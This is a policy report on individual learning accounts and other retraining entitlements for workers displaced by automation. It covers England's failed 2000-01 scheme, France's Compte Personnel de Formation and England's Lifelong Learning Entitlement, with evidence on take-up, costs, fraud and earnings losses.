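# Evidence from individual learning accounts on retraining workers displaced by automation

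## What individual learning accounts are and what displaced workers need from them

An individual learning account is a personal entitlement to training, held as a balance of money or hours of instruction. The holder spends it on approved courses and keeps any unspent balance when changing jobs. The best-known examples are the United Kingdom's accounts of 2000 to 2001, France's Compte Personnel de Formation (personal training account) and Singapore's SkillsFuture Credit. Governments designed them mainly for working adults in general. Displaced workers are people who lost a steady job because their employer cut, moved or automated the work. They are harder to help because many need a new occupation, and artificial intelligence may eventually be able to do that job too.

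### Accounts, vouchers and savings accounts

The standard classification comes from the OECD's *Individual Learning Accounts* (2019), a review of past and existing schemes. The OECD counts a scheme as an individual learning account only if training rights build up in it over time. The account is virtual, so no money moves until the holder takes a course. An individual savings account holds real money that the owner sets aside for training. The owner keeps whatever is unspent and, under some schemes, may use it for something else, such as retirement. A training voucher subsidises a course directly, often with a co-payment from the learner, and nothing accumulates from year to year. Vouchers are the most common form, and savings accounts are extremely rare. The OECD found only one true individual learning account, in France.

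A scheme can be called an account without meeting that strict standard. The American Individual Training Account, which public job centres issue to eligible jobseekers, is a voucher. Britain's and Singapore's schemes also fall short. The OECD has since relaxed the standard, and its later guide for governments, *Advancing Adult Skills through Individual Learning Accounts*, lists both France and Singapore as having most or all of the features of an ideal account. The guide also puts more weight on who is in control. A French worker can choose a course online and enrol without asking anyone, whereas an unemployed German who wants a training voucher must first consult the Federal Employment Agency and get its approval.

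A worker who has just been laid off may have several years' credit in an account and can spend it without an official's consent. But in France the yearly credit comes with employment, so someone with a short or interrupted work record has little to spend. The OECD notes that the French public employment service can top up such accounts, but a jobseeker who needs a top-up depends on an agency again.

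### From a training market to portable rights

*The Learning Age* (1998), a consultation paper from the Department for Education and Employment, set out the British government's early case for individual learning accounts. Its two principles were that individuals are the best judges of what and how to learn, and that they should share the cost with the state and employers. If learners controlled the money, colleges would have to respond to them. At this stage, ministers had in mind something closer to savings accounts. People would save and borrow through accounts offered by banks and other financial institutions, and the government would put up to £150 into each of up to a million accounts to start them off.

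Ministers were less clear about whom the accounts would serve. The day after the paper came out, the education minister Kim Howells told Parliament that the accounts would focus in particular on people out of work (Hansard, 1998). The paper offered accounts to anyone at work who put in some of their own money. It set aside an unspecified proportion for several groups with particular needs, including people trying to return to work.

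Other European countries ran pilots for similar reasons. *Promoting choice, responsibility and participation in training* (2008), a briefing from Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, gives the purpose as "to create a market for education and training". Cedefop already doubted that people with little education would use the savings form of the accounts, since they have little income to save and gain little from tax relief. Flanders excluded the unemployed from its vouchers.

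Individual learning accounts work only if workers can judge the courses they are buying. The OECD points out that individuals know much less than providers about the quality of a course and have little or no power to bargain over its price. Governments that introduced such schemes therefore often sped up the certification of training providers. Judging quality is especially hard for displaced workers choosing a course in a trade they have never practised.

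*Individual Learning Accounts* (Broecke, 2023), a presentation of the OECD's findings, contrasts the training market of the 1990s with the present aim of letting training rights follow people from one job or employment status to another. Training through an employer doesn't reach self-employed or gig workers, and it ends when the job does. In June 2022 the Council of the European Union recommended an account for every working-age adult, with entitlements that the holder keeps through unemployment and changes of job. The OECD reports that 14 of the 27 member states were planning, piloting or running such a scheme by 2024.

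Portability is useful to workers whose employer has closed because it guarantees that they keep their entitlement after the layoff. Whether the entitlement is large enough to do much good depends on how much the layoff cost them.

### What displacement costs

Displacement from a long-held job can do lasting financial harm, unlike most job losses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts people aged 20 and over as displaced if their plant or company closed or moved, or if their employer had too little work for them or abolished their position or shift. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans were displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years. In January 2026 about 66 per cent of them were working again. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 per cent in the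 survey two years earlier.

A before-and-after survey understates the loss, because most of these people would have had pay rises had they stayed. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) accounts for this by using social security records from 1974 to 2008 to compare displaced American men with similar men who kept their jobs. The displaced men were aged 50 or under, had spent at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people, and left when that employer shrank by at least 30 per cent within two years. In the first year, men displaced in a recession fell behind the comparison group by 39 per cent of their old pay, and they were still 15 to 20 per cent behind ten to twenty years later. Over 20 years, with future losses discounted at 5 per cent a year, the average loss was 1.4 years of former earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent at the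 time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent.

The estimate covers mass layoffs from all causes, so it does not isolate the effect of automation. It is also not specific to low-skilled workers, meaning those with little formal education or low measured literacy and numeracy. It does give the scale of the problem, and a 2005 review by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, found substantial long-term losses among less-educated workers too.

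Most of the loss comes after the worker has found another job, because the new job pays less. Jacobson and colleagues give two main reasons: some skills are worth a great deal to one firm or industry and little elsewhere, and firms that promote from within start newcomers near the bottom. A course cannot restore seniority, but it can supply missing skills, which are a large part of the problem. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skill requirements in online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation had changed, and attributed 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in the old occupation require skills that the displaced worker lacks, so the worker moves to an occupation where the old skills still count but the pay is lower. In a summary of the study, they explain that the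 measure tracks computer and software requirements between 2007 and 2017, so it predates the present wave of AI.

### Why a short course is not enough

How much training would it take to undo the loss? Jacobson and colleagues work through the case of a man whose annual earnings fall from $30,000 to $25,000. They assume that retraining pays as well as ordinary schooling, which returns about 7 per cent a year on everything put into it, lost wages included. To raise his earnings by $5,000 a year he would then need an investment of

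$5,000 / 0.07 ≈ $71,000.

That might pay for 20 months of training, with about $30,000 for the teaching and $40,000 for the wages he gives up while he studies. A typical public programme spent a tenth of this or less. According to the paper, a programme with direct costs of $3,000 should be expected to raise earnings by 2 or 3 per cent. Such a programme can still be worth the money, but it leaves the worker with nearly all of his loss.

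*The impact of community college retraining on older displaced workers*, a study of people who lost jobs in Washington State in the early 1990s, estimated that a full academic year of classes raised long-term earnings by about 7 per cent for men aged 35 and over and about 10 per cent for women. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2011) concluded in *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Dislocated Workers' Earnings Losses through Retraining* that it takes two years of high-return training to cut long-tenured displaced workers' earnings losses by at least half.

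Learning accounts are small compared with these figures. The average award in the European schemes that Cedefop surveyed in 2008 was around €300, and the OECD found in 2019 that most schemes still paid only for short courses that were unlikely to change anyone's skills much. An account need not cover the whole cost, because American state and local governments already cover about 80 per cent of the cost of community college. That would bring the man's $30,000 of teaching down to $6,000, which a generous account could pay, but he would still lose $40,000 in wages. The OECD counts forgone earnings among the largest costs of training and recommends that people be able to combine an account with paid leave or other income support.

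Retraining tends to be worth less to older workers because they have fewer years left to benefit from it. Jacobson and colleagues calculate that, with future gains discounted at 2 per cent a year, a course that costs $10,000 and adds $2,000 a year to earnings until retirement is worth a net $40,000 to a 30-year-old with 35 years of work left and $15,700 to a 50-year-old with 15. The gain also depends on an employer hiring a beginner, and a person can finish 20 months of study without getting the job they trained for. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, 73 per cent of long-tenured displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had found work by January 2026, compared with 57 per cent of those aged 55 to 64. The Congressional Research Service's *Older Displaced Workers* lists age discrimination and the cost of health insurance among the possible reasons why older applicants have fewer openings.

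The American programme Trade Adjustment Assistance belongs in the comparison because Congress created it, in 1962, specifically for displaced workers. It later began paying them extended unemployment benefits while they retrained, which learning accounts usually don't do. Researchers have also estimated its causal effects, and such estimates are scarce for learning accounts. Unlike holders of individual learning accounts, workers in the programme don't build up a balance, and they qualify only once the government has found that they lost their jobs because of foreign trade.

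### Two tests

To help displaced workers, a scheme must reach them, including the low-skilled, and those it reaches must do better than they would have without it.

Reach depends on take-up, the share of eligible people who use a scheme, and on who those users are. Administrative figures rarely show exactly how many users are displaced workers. A count of unemployed users includes people who resigned or never held a steady job. It also leaves out displaced workers who have already settled for a worse-paid job, although lower pay in a new job accounts for most of the loss from displacement.

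In a book chapter on why displaced workers seek training, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan describe the usual measure of its benefit as what trainees earn afterwards minus what they would have earned without the training. Nobody can observe the second figure, and the trainees' job-finding rate is not a substitute for it.

A retraining course can appear to help people find work even when it has no effect, because the people who take it may have been more likely to find work anyway. Suppose a factory closes, 200 people lose their jobs, and half of them take a course. Of the 100 trainees, 80 finished secondary school, compared with 20 of the 100 who did not train. Suppose also that, with or without the course, 80 per cent of people who finished school find work within a year, against 40 per cent of those who did not. Then 72 trainees find work (64 who finished school and 8 who did not), compared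 with 48 of the others (16 and 32). The 24-point gap comes entirely from the difference in schooling.

Economists call this selection bias, and the invented numbers are plausible. Jacobson and colleagues studied some 65,000 displaced workers in Washington State, about 15 per cent of whom completed a community college course around the time they lost their jobs. Among men under 35, 43 per cent of these trainees had already studied beyond high school, compared with 28 per cent of the other workers. Yet the trainees had earned about the same as the others before the layoff, and they tended to come from industries with weaker job growth, which would hold down their later earnings. Because the bias can run in either direction, an analyst cannot correct for it just by lowering the trainees' results.

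The remedy is a control group of similar people who did not get the programme. A lottery creates the best control group because chance decides who trains. Officials of the Buffalo Dislocated Worker Program assigned some applicants by lottery in the 1980s. Without a lottery, researchers compare trainees with non-trainees who have the same schooling, earnings history and former industry. This comparison would have exposed the factory course, but it is less reliable than a lottery because records rarely include ambition and family circumstances.

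A course can pass this test and the subsidy can still achieve little because of deadweight, the share of publicly funded training that people would have taken anyway. Suppose a government gives 1,000 people €500 each for a course, and 600 of them would otherwise have paid for it themselves. Deadweight is 60 per cent. The subsidy saves those 600 people €500 each but produces only 400 additional courses, at a cost to the state of €1,250 per additional course. If the course raises each person's pay by €1,000 a year, the 1,000 users together earn €1 million more a year, but only €400,000 of that is due to the scheme.

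Governments can reduce deadweight by restricting a scheme to people who would not otherwise train. But Broecke notes that checking who qualifies is a burden, and that an entitlement tied to membership of a target group may lapse when the holder's circumstances change, which defeats the purpose of portability. As an alternative, he suggests giving everyone an account and varying the amount of support with the holder's circumstances.

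## The United Kingdom's Individual Learning Accounts, 2000 to 2001

The British scheme opened in September 2000 and collapsed amid fraud fourteen months later. It offered an account to almost any adult, and the size of the subsidy depended on the course rather than the learner's circumstances. The best records are for England, where the education department ran the scheme with Capita, an outsourcing company. The fullest history is *Individual Learning Accounts* (2002) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

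### How an account worked

The government never offered the public the savings accounts that ministers had proposed in 1998. After two years of consultation and trials, the department concluded that people did not want to save for learning and that banks did not want huge numbers of tiny balances. It kept the name but offered a discount on course fees instead, which made the scheme a voucher in the OECD's terms. Each "account" was only a record of the discounts a person had claimed, up to a limit.

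Anyone aged 19 or over who met the residence rules could apply for an account number from the Individual Learning Account Centre, which Capita ran. The holder chose a course, gave the number to the training provider and paid part of the fee. The provider entered the booking in Capita's database up to six months ahead and confirmed it once the course had begun. Capita then added the claim to a payment file, and the department authorised the payment and sent it to the provider. The provider earned the subsidy when the learner started, whether or not the learner finished.

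The scheme offered three subsidies. The first million users could get £150 towards an eligible course if they contributed at least £25. A second subsidy paid 20 per cent of the fee for a broad range of courses, up to £100. A third paid 80 per cent of the fee for listed basic courses in computing and mathematics, with no limit at first and a limit of £200 per account from October 2000. On a £250 computing course, the state would pay £200 and the learner £50. On a £1,000 vocational course, the 20 per cent subsidy would be limited to £100, and the learner would pay the remaining £900.

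These sums could help with a short course. The National Audit Office describes one user, an unemployed painter and decorator of 33, who heard about the accounts at his job centre and planned to learn to drive heavy goods vehicles to get steadier work. But the rules excluded higher education and professional qualifications, and the accounts paid nothing towards living costs. The accounts could not have funded the 20 months of retraining in Jacobson and colleagues' worked example.

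### How the scheme failed

The department had piloted accounts in 1998 and 1999 through local Training and Enterprise Councils. The councils already knew most of the providers and held them to minimum standards, and some checked prospectuses for prices raised to exploit the subsidy. The national scheme had none of these safeguards. In the Committee of Public Accounts' *Minutes of Evidence* (2002), David Normington, the department's most senior official, told MPs that the department changed direction at the end of 1999 and should have stopped to replan. It went ahead because the government had promised a million accounts in its manifesto. Four of the six bidders invited to tender withdrew, mostly because they thought the timetable unrealistic, and the other two merged their bids. Capita signed the contract, worth about £55 million, in June 2000, three months before the launch.

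To register, a provider needed only to supply bank and insurance details and declare that it followed health and safety rules. The department deliberately left out any check on quality because it wanted new and smaller providers to enter the market and expected competition to remove the bad ones. The Further Education Funding Council, which financed colleges, warned in June 2000 that firms that had exploited an earlier system of franchised college courses might also exploit the accounts. The number of registered providers rose from 2,241 in September 2000 to 8,910 in November 2001, and fewer than a fifth were in the public sector.

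Capita had designed its system on the understanding that providers would already have some form of accreditation and would have listed their courses in a national database. That database turned out to be incompatible with Capita's, so the department dropped the link and let providers certify their own courses as eligible. The National Audit Office found ineligible bookings, including 92 for "North star crystals" and ten for "Summer Glastonbury 2001".

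No one verified who the learners were, either. Capita proposed checking applicants' National Insurance numbers, but the department rejected this in light of data protection law and relied on what applicants told it. Capita also sent providers 8.3 million blank application forms, which they could fill in for learners. A single firm could therefore recruit a learner, vouch for their eligibility, certify its own course and claim the money.

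The department had expected trouble attracting people, so it saw rapid growth as good news. Officials learned of two suspect providers in December 2000, but investigators concluded that neither had broken the rules. The number of accounts passed a million in May 2001, and Normington recalled hearing the scheme described as a possible "success story" when he took up his post. Capita supplied regular figures on activity, but the department lacked the staff to study them, and neither side produced exception reports, which pick out unusual claims. As a result, the department did not notice that 13 providers had each registered more than 10,000 account holders, or that 20 had each received more than £1.5 million.

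Complaints gave little warning of abuse. By the end of October 2001 there had been about 8,400, or one for every 300 accounts. When Capita eventually sorted complaints by type, two thirds concerned money taken from an account without the holder's consent. Other holders could not have complained because they did not know they had an account. York Consulting, which evaluated the scheme for the department, found that this was true of a third of the 4,000 listed holders it questioned, according to Personnel Today's *Individuals in the dark over learning accounts*.

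On 24 October 2001 the education secretary announced that the scheme would end on 7 December. The six weeks' notice gave providers time to rush in more claims, and total claims rose by 20 per cent between October and November. Some providers searched for unused accounts. Registered providers were supposed to open only the accounts of people who had signed up with them, but the database let them search for others, and the account numbers followed a sequence that was easy to guess. Normington said that in the final week some providers ran computer programs around the clock to get into accounts and withdraw money.

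On 21 November 2001 a provider told the department that someone had offered to sell it account numbers. The next day the provider gave investigators a disk of names, addresses and account numbers, which the department confirmed were genuine. On police advice, ministers shut the English scheme on 23 November. Northern Ireland closed its version the same day, and Scotland followed on 20 December. Official documents also mention 7 December, which was the planned closing date in England.

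### What it cost

People and providers had opened 2.62 million accounts in England, and about 1.5 million of these had been used to book a course. Spending reached £274.7 million by the end of March 2002, 38 per cent over the £199 million budget. These totals come from a later audit, the National Audit Office's *Department for Education and Skills Resource Account 2001-02*, which also accepted the department's estimate that £97 million of the payments were irregular. Up to £67 million of this was fraud or serious irregularity, such as claims for fictitious learners. The other £30 million or so paid for good courses that providers had delivered, but the claims broke the rules, for instance because the learner had not paid the full contribution.

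According to Accountancy Age's *ILA fraud costs reach £97m*, Edward Leigh, who chaired the Committee of Public Accounts, said that half of the budget had probably gone in "fraud and abuse". His estimate is right only if the £30 million counts as abuse. Fraud and serious irregularity took at most 24 per cent of actual spending.

By August 2002 the department's compliance unit was checking about 560 providers, and a separate unit had investigated another 133 over more serious suspicions and passed about a hundred of those cases to the police. Police made sixty arrests over the next few months, but by the time of the later audit the courts had convicted only one provider.

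### Who used the accounts

The department never made displaced workers a target group. It aimed its marketing at people aged 19 to 30 with low qualifications, the self-employed, women returning to work, non-professional school staff and ethnic minorities. It set no numerical targets for these groups and never defined "low qualifications" or "returners". Unemployed people were not listed as a separate group, although Kim Howells had named them as a focus in 1998.

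On the application form, 205,972 account holders described themselves as returning to work, or 18 per cent of those who answered the question. More than half of all holders left it blank. More than half of those returning to work were women. Some may have been laid off, while others had been at home with children, but the form did not separate the two groups. About 8 per cent of holders were self-employed, similar to the share in the wider economy. The National Audit Office gives no figure for displaced workers.

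York Consulting's first evaluation, Owens's *Evaluation of Individual Learning Accounts* (2001), drew on telephone interviews with more than 1,000 users. According to a summary by TrainingZone, a website for trainers, 84 per cent of users already held a qualification, 39 per cent had one at roughly degree level or above, and 43 per cent were in managerial or professional jobs. A later Capita survey found that a smaller share, about a quarter, were graduates, but even by that figure the scheme had moved far from serving mainly people with few skills.

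Tes' *‘Fraud’ is traced to confusion* reports that 62 per cent of users in York Consulting's second survey said they would have chosen their course even without the funding. If they were right, deadweight was 62 per cent, and a £150 subsidy cost the state about £395 for each additional learner. But people are not very reliable judges of what they would have done, and reports of the survey differ slightly. The Tes article also gives a figure of 50 per cent for those who said they could not have paid without the account, so at least 12 per cent must have agreed with both statements. The National Audit Office puts the second figure at 38 per cent, in which case the two groups need not overlap.

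Pilots in six places showed that accounts could reach people with fewer qualifications. From January 2001 the department paid community organisations to recruit people with low skills. A quarter of the account holders they signed up had no qualifications, compared with 16 per cent nationally, and three quarters of those who used their accounts said they could not otherwise have paid for the training. But recruitment was slow and took more staff time than expected. By the time the scheme closed, the organisations had opened 3,279 accounts against a target of 11,100 for the end of the year.

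The effect of the training on pay is unknown. Over 90 per cent of learners told York Consulting that their course had met or exceeded expectations, but about 65 per cent of all courses were in information technology, often at beginner level, and learners can be satisfied with a beginner course without earning more afterwards. The department had planned to follow a group of account holders for three years and study the scheme's impact. When the scheme closed, the National Audit Office had satisfaction surveys to report but no comparison with a control group.

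### Was the idea at fault, or the way it was run?

Parliament mostly blamed the way the scheme was run. The education select committee found Capita and the department equally to blame but still saw promise in a broadly available training scheme, according to TrainingZone's *ILAs*. The Committee of Public Accounts concluded that the department had pursued numbers at the expense of quality, under a "tight timetable of its own making", according to Tes' *Search for quantity over quality at root of scheme’s collapse* (2003). Poor administration is a persuasive explanation for the fraud. Identity checks, tighter access to the database and a weekly list of the largest claimants would have been ordinary precautions, and advisers or bidders had raised several of the risks before the launch.

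Some controls, though, were missing because ministers had left learners to judge the courses and saw little need for officials to do it. But the National Audit Office thought the people the department most wanted to attract were probably among the least able to compare providers, and 45 per cent of account holders in one survey had first heard of the scheme from a provider. Someone who pays £25 towards a £175 course also has little reason to object to the price. Fraudsters later exploited the French and Singaporean schemes too, so the danger was not limited to Capita's database.

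Better administration would have stopped the fictitious learners, but it would not have changed who the real ones were. The graduates and managers in the surveys broke no rules, and they enrolled because the scheme was open to everyone, providers did much of the marketing, and the subsidy was most useful to people who already knew what they wanted to study. For displaced workers, this design fault was more serious than the weak administration.

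Scotland's first scheme had problems similar to England's. Scotland's auditor general judged that almost a quarter of the £18.8 million claimed by providers was probably fraudulent, according to Public Finance's *Scotlands ILA scheme was hit by 25% fraud* (2003). English ministers put their replacement on hold in October 2002, but Scotland started again in 2004 with a narrower scheme, ILA Scotland. Its main grant was worth up to £200 a year and went only to people on low incomes, who could spend it with approved providers. The scheme lasted until 2017, when another small training grant replaced it.

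That record suggests that a government can run accounts without disaster if it limits who may use them and who may sell training through them. An income limit should also reduce deadweight. But £200 buys a short course, so the Scottish scheme offers little evidence on whether an account can help someone move into a new occupation. *Evaluation of Individual Learning Accounts Scotland (ILA Scotland)*, by Gallacher, Boyd and colleagues, included studies of providers and intermediary agencies, which help show how a scheme runs but cannot establish its effect on earnings.

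### England's Lifelong Learning Entitlement

England now has a far larger personal entitlement, the Lifelong Learning Entitlement, but it is a loan. Applications opened on 30 October 2026 for courses starting between January and August 2027 (Student Loans Company, *Applications for the Lifelong Learning Entitlement (LLE) are now open*, 2026). They were due to open in February 2025 but were postponed twice (Chowen, *Budget 2024 lifelong learning entitlement delayed again*, 2024), then a third time by about a month (Mellor, *LLE applications delayed again for 'testing'*, 2026). In early December 2026 nobody had started a course under the new system, so there are no results to judge.

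A person who has never had student finance can borrow up to £39,160 for tuition, enough for about four years of full-time study, and can see the remaining balance in an online account. Students on courses taught in person can also borrow up to £15,415 a year for living costs, which could replace part of the wages a worker gives up to study. The accounts of 2000 did not offer loans for living costs.

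The entitlement suits some displaced workers much better than others. It covers levels 4 to 6, from first-year university standard to a full bachelor's degree, according to the government's policy paper *Lifelong learning entitlement*. Someone who first needs basic literacy, numeracy or school-level qualifications must find other funding. Tuition loans stop at age 60. A graduate who has already borrowed for a three-year degree typically has one year of funding left, although extra loans are available for full courses in nursing, teaching, social work and a few other professions.

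Learners can also borrow for single modules worth at least a quarter of a full-time year, but only within higher technical qualifications or ten priority subject groups, including computing, engineering and nursing. The checks on providers are much stricter than in 2000. Every provider must register with the Office for Students, the university regulator, and those offering modules must pass a further check and may not franchise the teaching. In *What does the Lifelong Learning Entitlement mean for post-18 education?*, an Institute for Fiscal Studies analysis, Tahir cautions that financial support alone may not be enough to raise adults' skills.

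A loan also leaves the learner with more of the risk than a grant does. Borrowers repay 9 per cent of earnings above £25,000 a year, and the state cancels any remaining debt after 40 years. A displaced worker with no earlier student loan might be able to earn £27,000 without retraining. If a course raises that to £30,000, the worker repays £450 a year out of a gain of £3,000. If the course makes no difference, the worker still repays £180 a year. Someone who earns £25,000 or less after the course repays nothing, and the taxpayer bears the loss.

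## France's Compte Personnel de Formation

France also gives adults a personal training entitlement, but as a grant they never repay. The Compte Personnel de Formation opened in 2015, and since November 2019 people have been able to spend it through an app without involving their employer. By the end of 2025 they had signed up for 9.9 million courses this way, including some they later cancelled. That total comes from *Les chiffres-clés*, a fact sheet from Caisse des Dépôts, the state-owned financial institution that runs the accounts.

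### How the account works

Anyone aged 16 or over who works or is looking for work can hold an account, but people earn the yearly credit by working. Private-sector employees and self-employed people who work at least half time receive €500 a year, up to a ceiling of €5,000. Disabled people and people without even a CAP or BEP, the basic French vocational certificates, receive €800 a year, up to €8,000. Anyone who works less than half time gets proportionately less. *Rapport d'information sur la régulation du compte personnel de formation* (Capus, 2026), an audit for the Senate's finance committee, describes these rules. Civil servants have a less generous version. They receive 25 hours of training a year, up to 150, and can use them only with their employer's agreement.

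Holders pay no contributions, and the credit does not depend on their wages. The money comes mainly from levies on employers. France compétences, the public agency that finances and regulates vocational training, passes it to Caisse des Dépôts as people take courses. In 2024 the agency covered 90 per cent of the cost and account holders 5 per cent, according to its *Le compte personnel de formation* (2025). The rest came from France Travail, the public employment service, and from employers and other funders.

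The account originally held hours of training, which workers earned at 24 a year up to 120, then 12 a year up to 150, according to FEETS-FO's *CPF* (2026), a trade union guide. Workers could choose only courses on official lists, and they had to apply through their employer or the body that collected training levies in their industry. Capus notes that a worker in one industry could not take courses listed for another, which made it hard to change occupation. A 2018 law abolished the lists. At the start of 2019, the government converted the hours into euros at €15 each, so a full balance of 150 hours became €2,250.

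Caisse des Dépôts then launched the app, Mon Compte Formation. Holders use it to check their balance, choose a course and ask the provider for a quote. If the price exceeds the balance, they can pay the difference by card or seek extra funding. Most courses must lead to a certificate in one of two national registers, one for full occupational qualifications, such as nursing assistant, and the other for narrower certificates, such as an English test or a forklift permit. A few courses need no certificate, including driving lessons and skills assessments, in which an adviser helps someone assess their abilities and plan a career.

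A balance in euros is easier to understand than one in hours, but it loses value as prices rise. The yearly credit has stayed at €500 since 2019. In *La formation professionnelle financée par le CPF en 2025*, Frémont (2026) calculated for Caisse des Dépôts that the price of comparable courses rose by 3.8 per cent in 2025 alone. Training cost an average of about €25 an hour that year, so a year's credit bought about 20 hours, compared with the 24 that workers used to earn. Courses for full occupational qualifications are much cheaper, at about €10 an hour in 2024, so the same credit buys more hours of them.

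France Travail can top up a jobseeker's account, but an adviser decides each case after looking at the person's plans for returning to work. In 2024, France Travail topped up 25,300 courses, about 5 per cent of those that registered jobseekers took with their accounts. The average top-up from 2021 to 2024 was €1,723, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Rapport annuel 2024*.

Employers can contribute voluntarily, and the law sometimes requires them to. An employer that dismisses someone for refusing a new contract under certain collective agreements must add at least €3,000 to that person's account. Between 2020 and 2024, about 4,600 dismissed workers received a total of €15.1 million this way and spent no more than €2 million of it. The low spending does not prove that few of them trained, because the app uses up a holder's ordinary credit first.

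### Co-payments and spending limits

On 2 May 2024 the government introduced a compulsory co-payment of €100 per course. Jobseekers are exempt, as are workers whose employer or industry training fund contributes to the course and those using credit earned through hazardous work or received after a workplace accident or illness. The charge rises with inflation and was €103.20 at the start of 2026. *CPF 2026* (Duplaa, 2026) reports that the government raised it to €150 later that year. FEETS-FO objects that even a small charge puts the lowest-paid workers at a disadvantage.

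The government has also narrowed what the account can buy. In February 2025 it withdrew funding for uncertified courses in starting a business. Since 26 February 2026 an account can pay at most €1,500 towards one of the narrower certificates, €1,600 towards a skills assessment and €900 towards a car or motorcycle licence. Only jobseekers and people with co-funding can now use it for these licences. Full occupational qualifications have no cap. Capus estimates the combined saving from the restrictions since 2024 at about €950 million in a full year.

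Registered jobseekers are exempt from the co-payment and can still use their accounts to pay for driving lessons. A worker who expects to be laid off and wants to retrain beforehand has to make the co-payment like any other employee, unless the employer or another funder contributes.

In September 2026 the labour minister's staff said that, under the government's plans for the 2027 budget, employees without co-funding would pay an increased charge of €350 for courses outside a list of priorities, according to MoneyVox's *CPF* (2026). Courses in AI would attract more co-funding, according to 24matins' *CPF* (2026). A government source said on 1 October that the increase would apply to courses requested from that day, according to MoneyVox's *Budget 2027* (2026). The trade union confederation CFDT opposes the charge, the priority list and a planned questionnaire about the holder's career goals.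 The plans would give officials back some say in what people study, which the 2018 reform had largely ended.

### Fraud and the response

The app quickly created a large, lightly regulated market. People took 2.1 million courses through it in 2021, twice as many as in its first thirteen months, and more than 20,000 providers were selling training. France's national audit court concluded in 2023 that this growth had come with increasing fraud and a drift away from the scheme's original purpose of improving skills.

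Capus describes three main methods of fraud. Some providers paid account holders, in cash or gifts, to sign up for fictitious or ineligible courses. Some fraudsters stole the identities of account holders or legitimate training firms. Others taught real courses that did not qualify for public money, or charged far more than the courses cost to run.

Nobody knows exactly how much fraudsters have taken from the Compte Personnel de Formation. Tracfin, the finance ministry's intelligence unit, counted €43 million in 2021 from reports of suspicious activity alone, more than five times as much as in 2020. Officials inferred a high estimate of about €250 million a year from the effect of controls introduced in late 2022, which would be roughly a tenth of the €2.6 billion committed to courses that year. In England, fraud and serious irregularity accounted for up to 24 per cent of spending on individual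 learning accounts.

France responded by adding several checks that England had left out. In October 2022 Caisse des Dépôts began requiring account holders to prove their identity through a secure government login. Two months later parliament banned firms from canvassing them. Providers must now hold a quality certificate and pass a registration check. In 2024 Caisse des Dépôts rejected 5,921 applications and accepted 1,520, and by the end of 2025 about 14,100 providers remained. France compétences also removed many weak certificates, so its registers are now 35 per cent smaller than in 2021.

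Some fraud continues. In 2024, account holders filed 5,196 reports of identity theft, and 2,282 people got their credit back. Capus finds that the authorities now control the problem better and that many fraudsters have moved on to apprenticeship subsidies. According to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mon compte formation* (2026), its agreement with the government for 2026 to 2028 includes a promise of stronger action against fraud.

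France tightened these controls without closing the scheme, which suggests that an account that lets people buy courses directly can survive fraud. But the number of recorded courses fell by 36 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Part of that fall probably reflects courses that never took place, so figures for the early years of the app overstate how much training people received.

### Who uses the account

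The move to euros and the app changed the number and mix of users. Caisse des Dépôts' *Le Compte personnel de formation*, a summary of the first ten years, reports 2.3 million courses from 2015 to 2019 and 7.3 million from 2020 to 2024. The average price fell from €2,282 to €1,428. Between the two periods, the share of users who were jobseekers fell from 48 to 32 per cent, while the share with little or no qualification rose from 9 to 18 per cent.

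Jobseekers' share of users fell because use by people in work grew faster, but jobseekers still seem to have taken more courses. If the shares of users also hold for courses, jobseekers took about 1.1 million courses in the first five years and 2.3 million in the next five. By the same rough method, courses taken by people with little or no qualification rose from about 200,000 to 1.3 million. Even allowing for fraud, the simpler scheme seems to have reached many more people with few qualifications.

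Most people with a Compte Personnel de Formation have never used it. By the end of 2024, 5.75 million people had taken a course through the app, about 16 per cent of the 36.7 million who had credit.

In 2025 people took 1,235,417 courses, after cancellations, at an average price of €1,785 and an average length of 79 hours. Registered jobseekers accounted for 42 per cent, up from 34 per cent in 2024. According to Frémont's figures, jobseekers took 9 per cent more courses than in 2024, which alone would have raised their share to only 36 per cent. The rest of the increase came from everyone else taking 21 per cent fewer. Some of that decline came from people combining several short courses into one to avoid paying the charge twice.

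The co-payment may have put off less-educated workers most. France compétences found that users in 2024 were younger, better educated and more often male than before. Among users in work, 32 per cent had not reached the baccalauréat, the exam taken at about 18, down from an average of 38 per cent over the previous three years. The change was smaller among jobseekers, who did not have to pay. But the co-payment cannot explain the whole change, because the share of users with little education had already begun to fall in 2023, and a rush for motorcycle licences in early 2024 brought in many young men.

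French sources measure education in several ways, and their figures can seem to conflict. The breakdown for 2024 in Caisse des Dépôts' annual report makes it possible to reconcile them:

| Highest qualification | All users | Jobseekers | People in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or lower secondary only | 14.2% | 17.0% | 12.8% |
| Vocational certificate below the baccalauréat | 21.2% | 24.8% | 19.4% |
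| Baccalauréat or equivalent | 22.7% | 23.5% | 22.2% |
| Two or more years of higher education | 40.4% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Unknown | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The first row corresponds to "little or no qualification", the group that averaged 18 per cent over 2020 to 2024. Adding the second row gives 35 per cent below the baccalauréat. Adding the third gives 58 per cent with the baccalauréat or less, the figure Capus uses to argue that the scheme has opened up access to training. Caisse des Dépôts' fact sheet for 2025 gives 60 per cent as "below" the baccalauréat, but that figure makes sense only if it includes people who passed the exam. Low-skilled people made up between 14 and 35 per cent of users in 2024, depending on the definition.

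Among jobseekers who used the account, 42 per cent had not reached the baccalauréat, the same share as among all unemployed people in France. Less-educated jobseekers therefore used the account in proportion to their numbers.

None of these figures is specific to displaced workers. Capus points out that jobseekers must have worked to build up credit, so those who use the account are not the ones furthest from work.

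The account is the most common way for unemployed people in France to get training. They used it for about 472,000 of the 1.14 million courses they started in 2024, according to France compétences' *Les formations à destination des personnes en recherche d'emploi* (2025). But those courses lasted 92 hours on average, while other training for jobseekers, which regional councils and France Travail mostly fund, lasted 4.4 months.

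### What people buy

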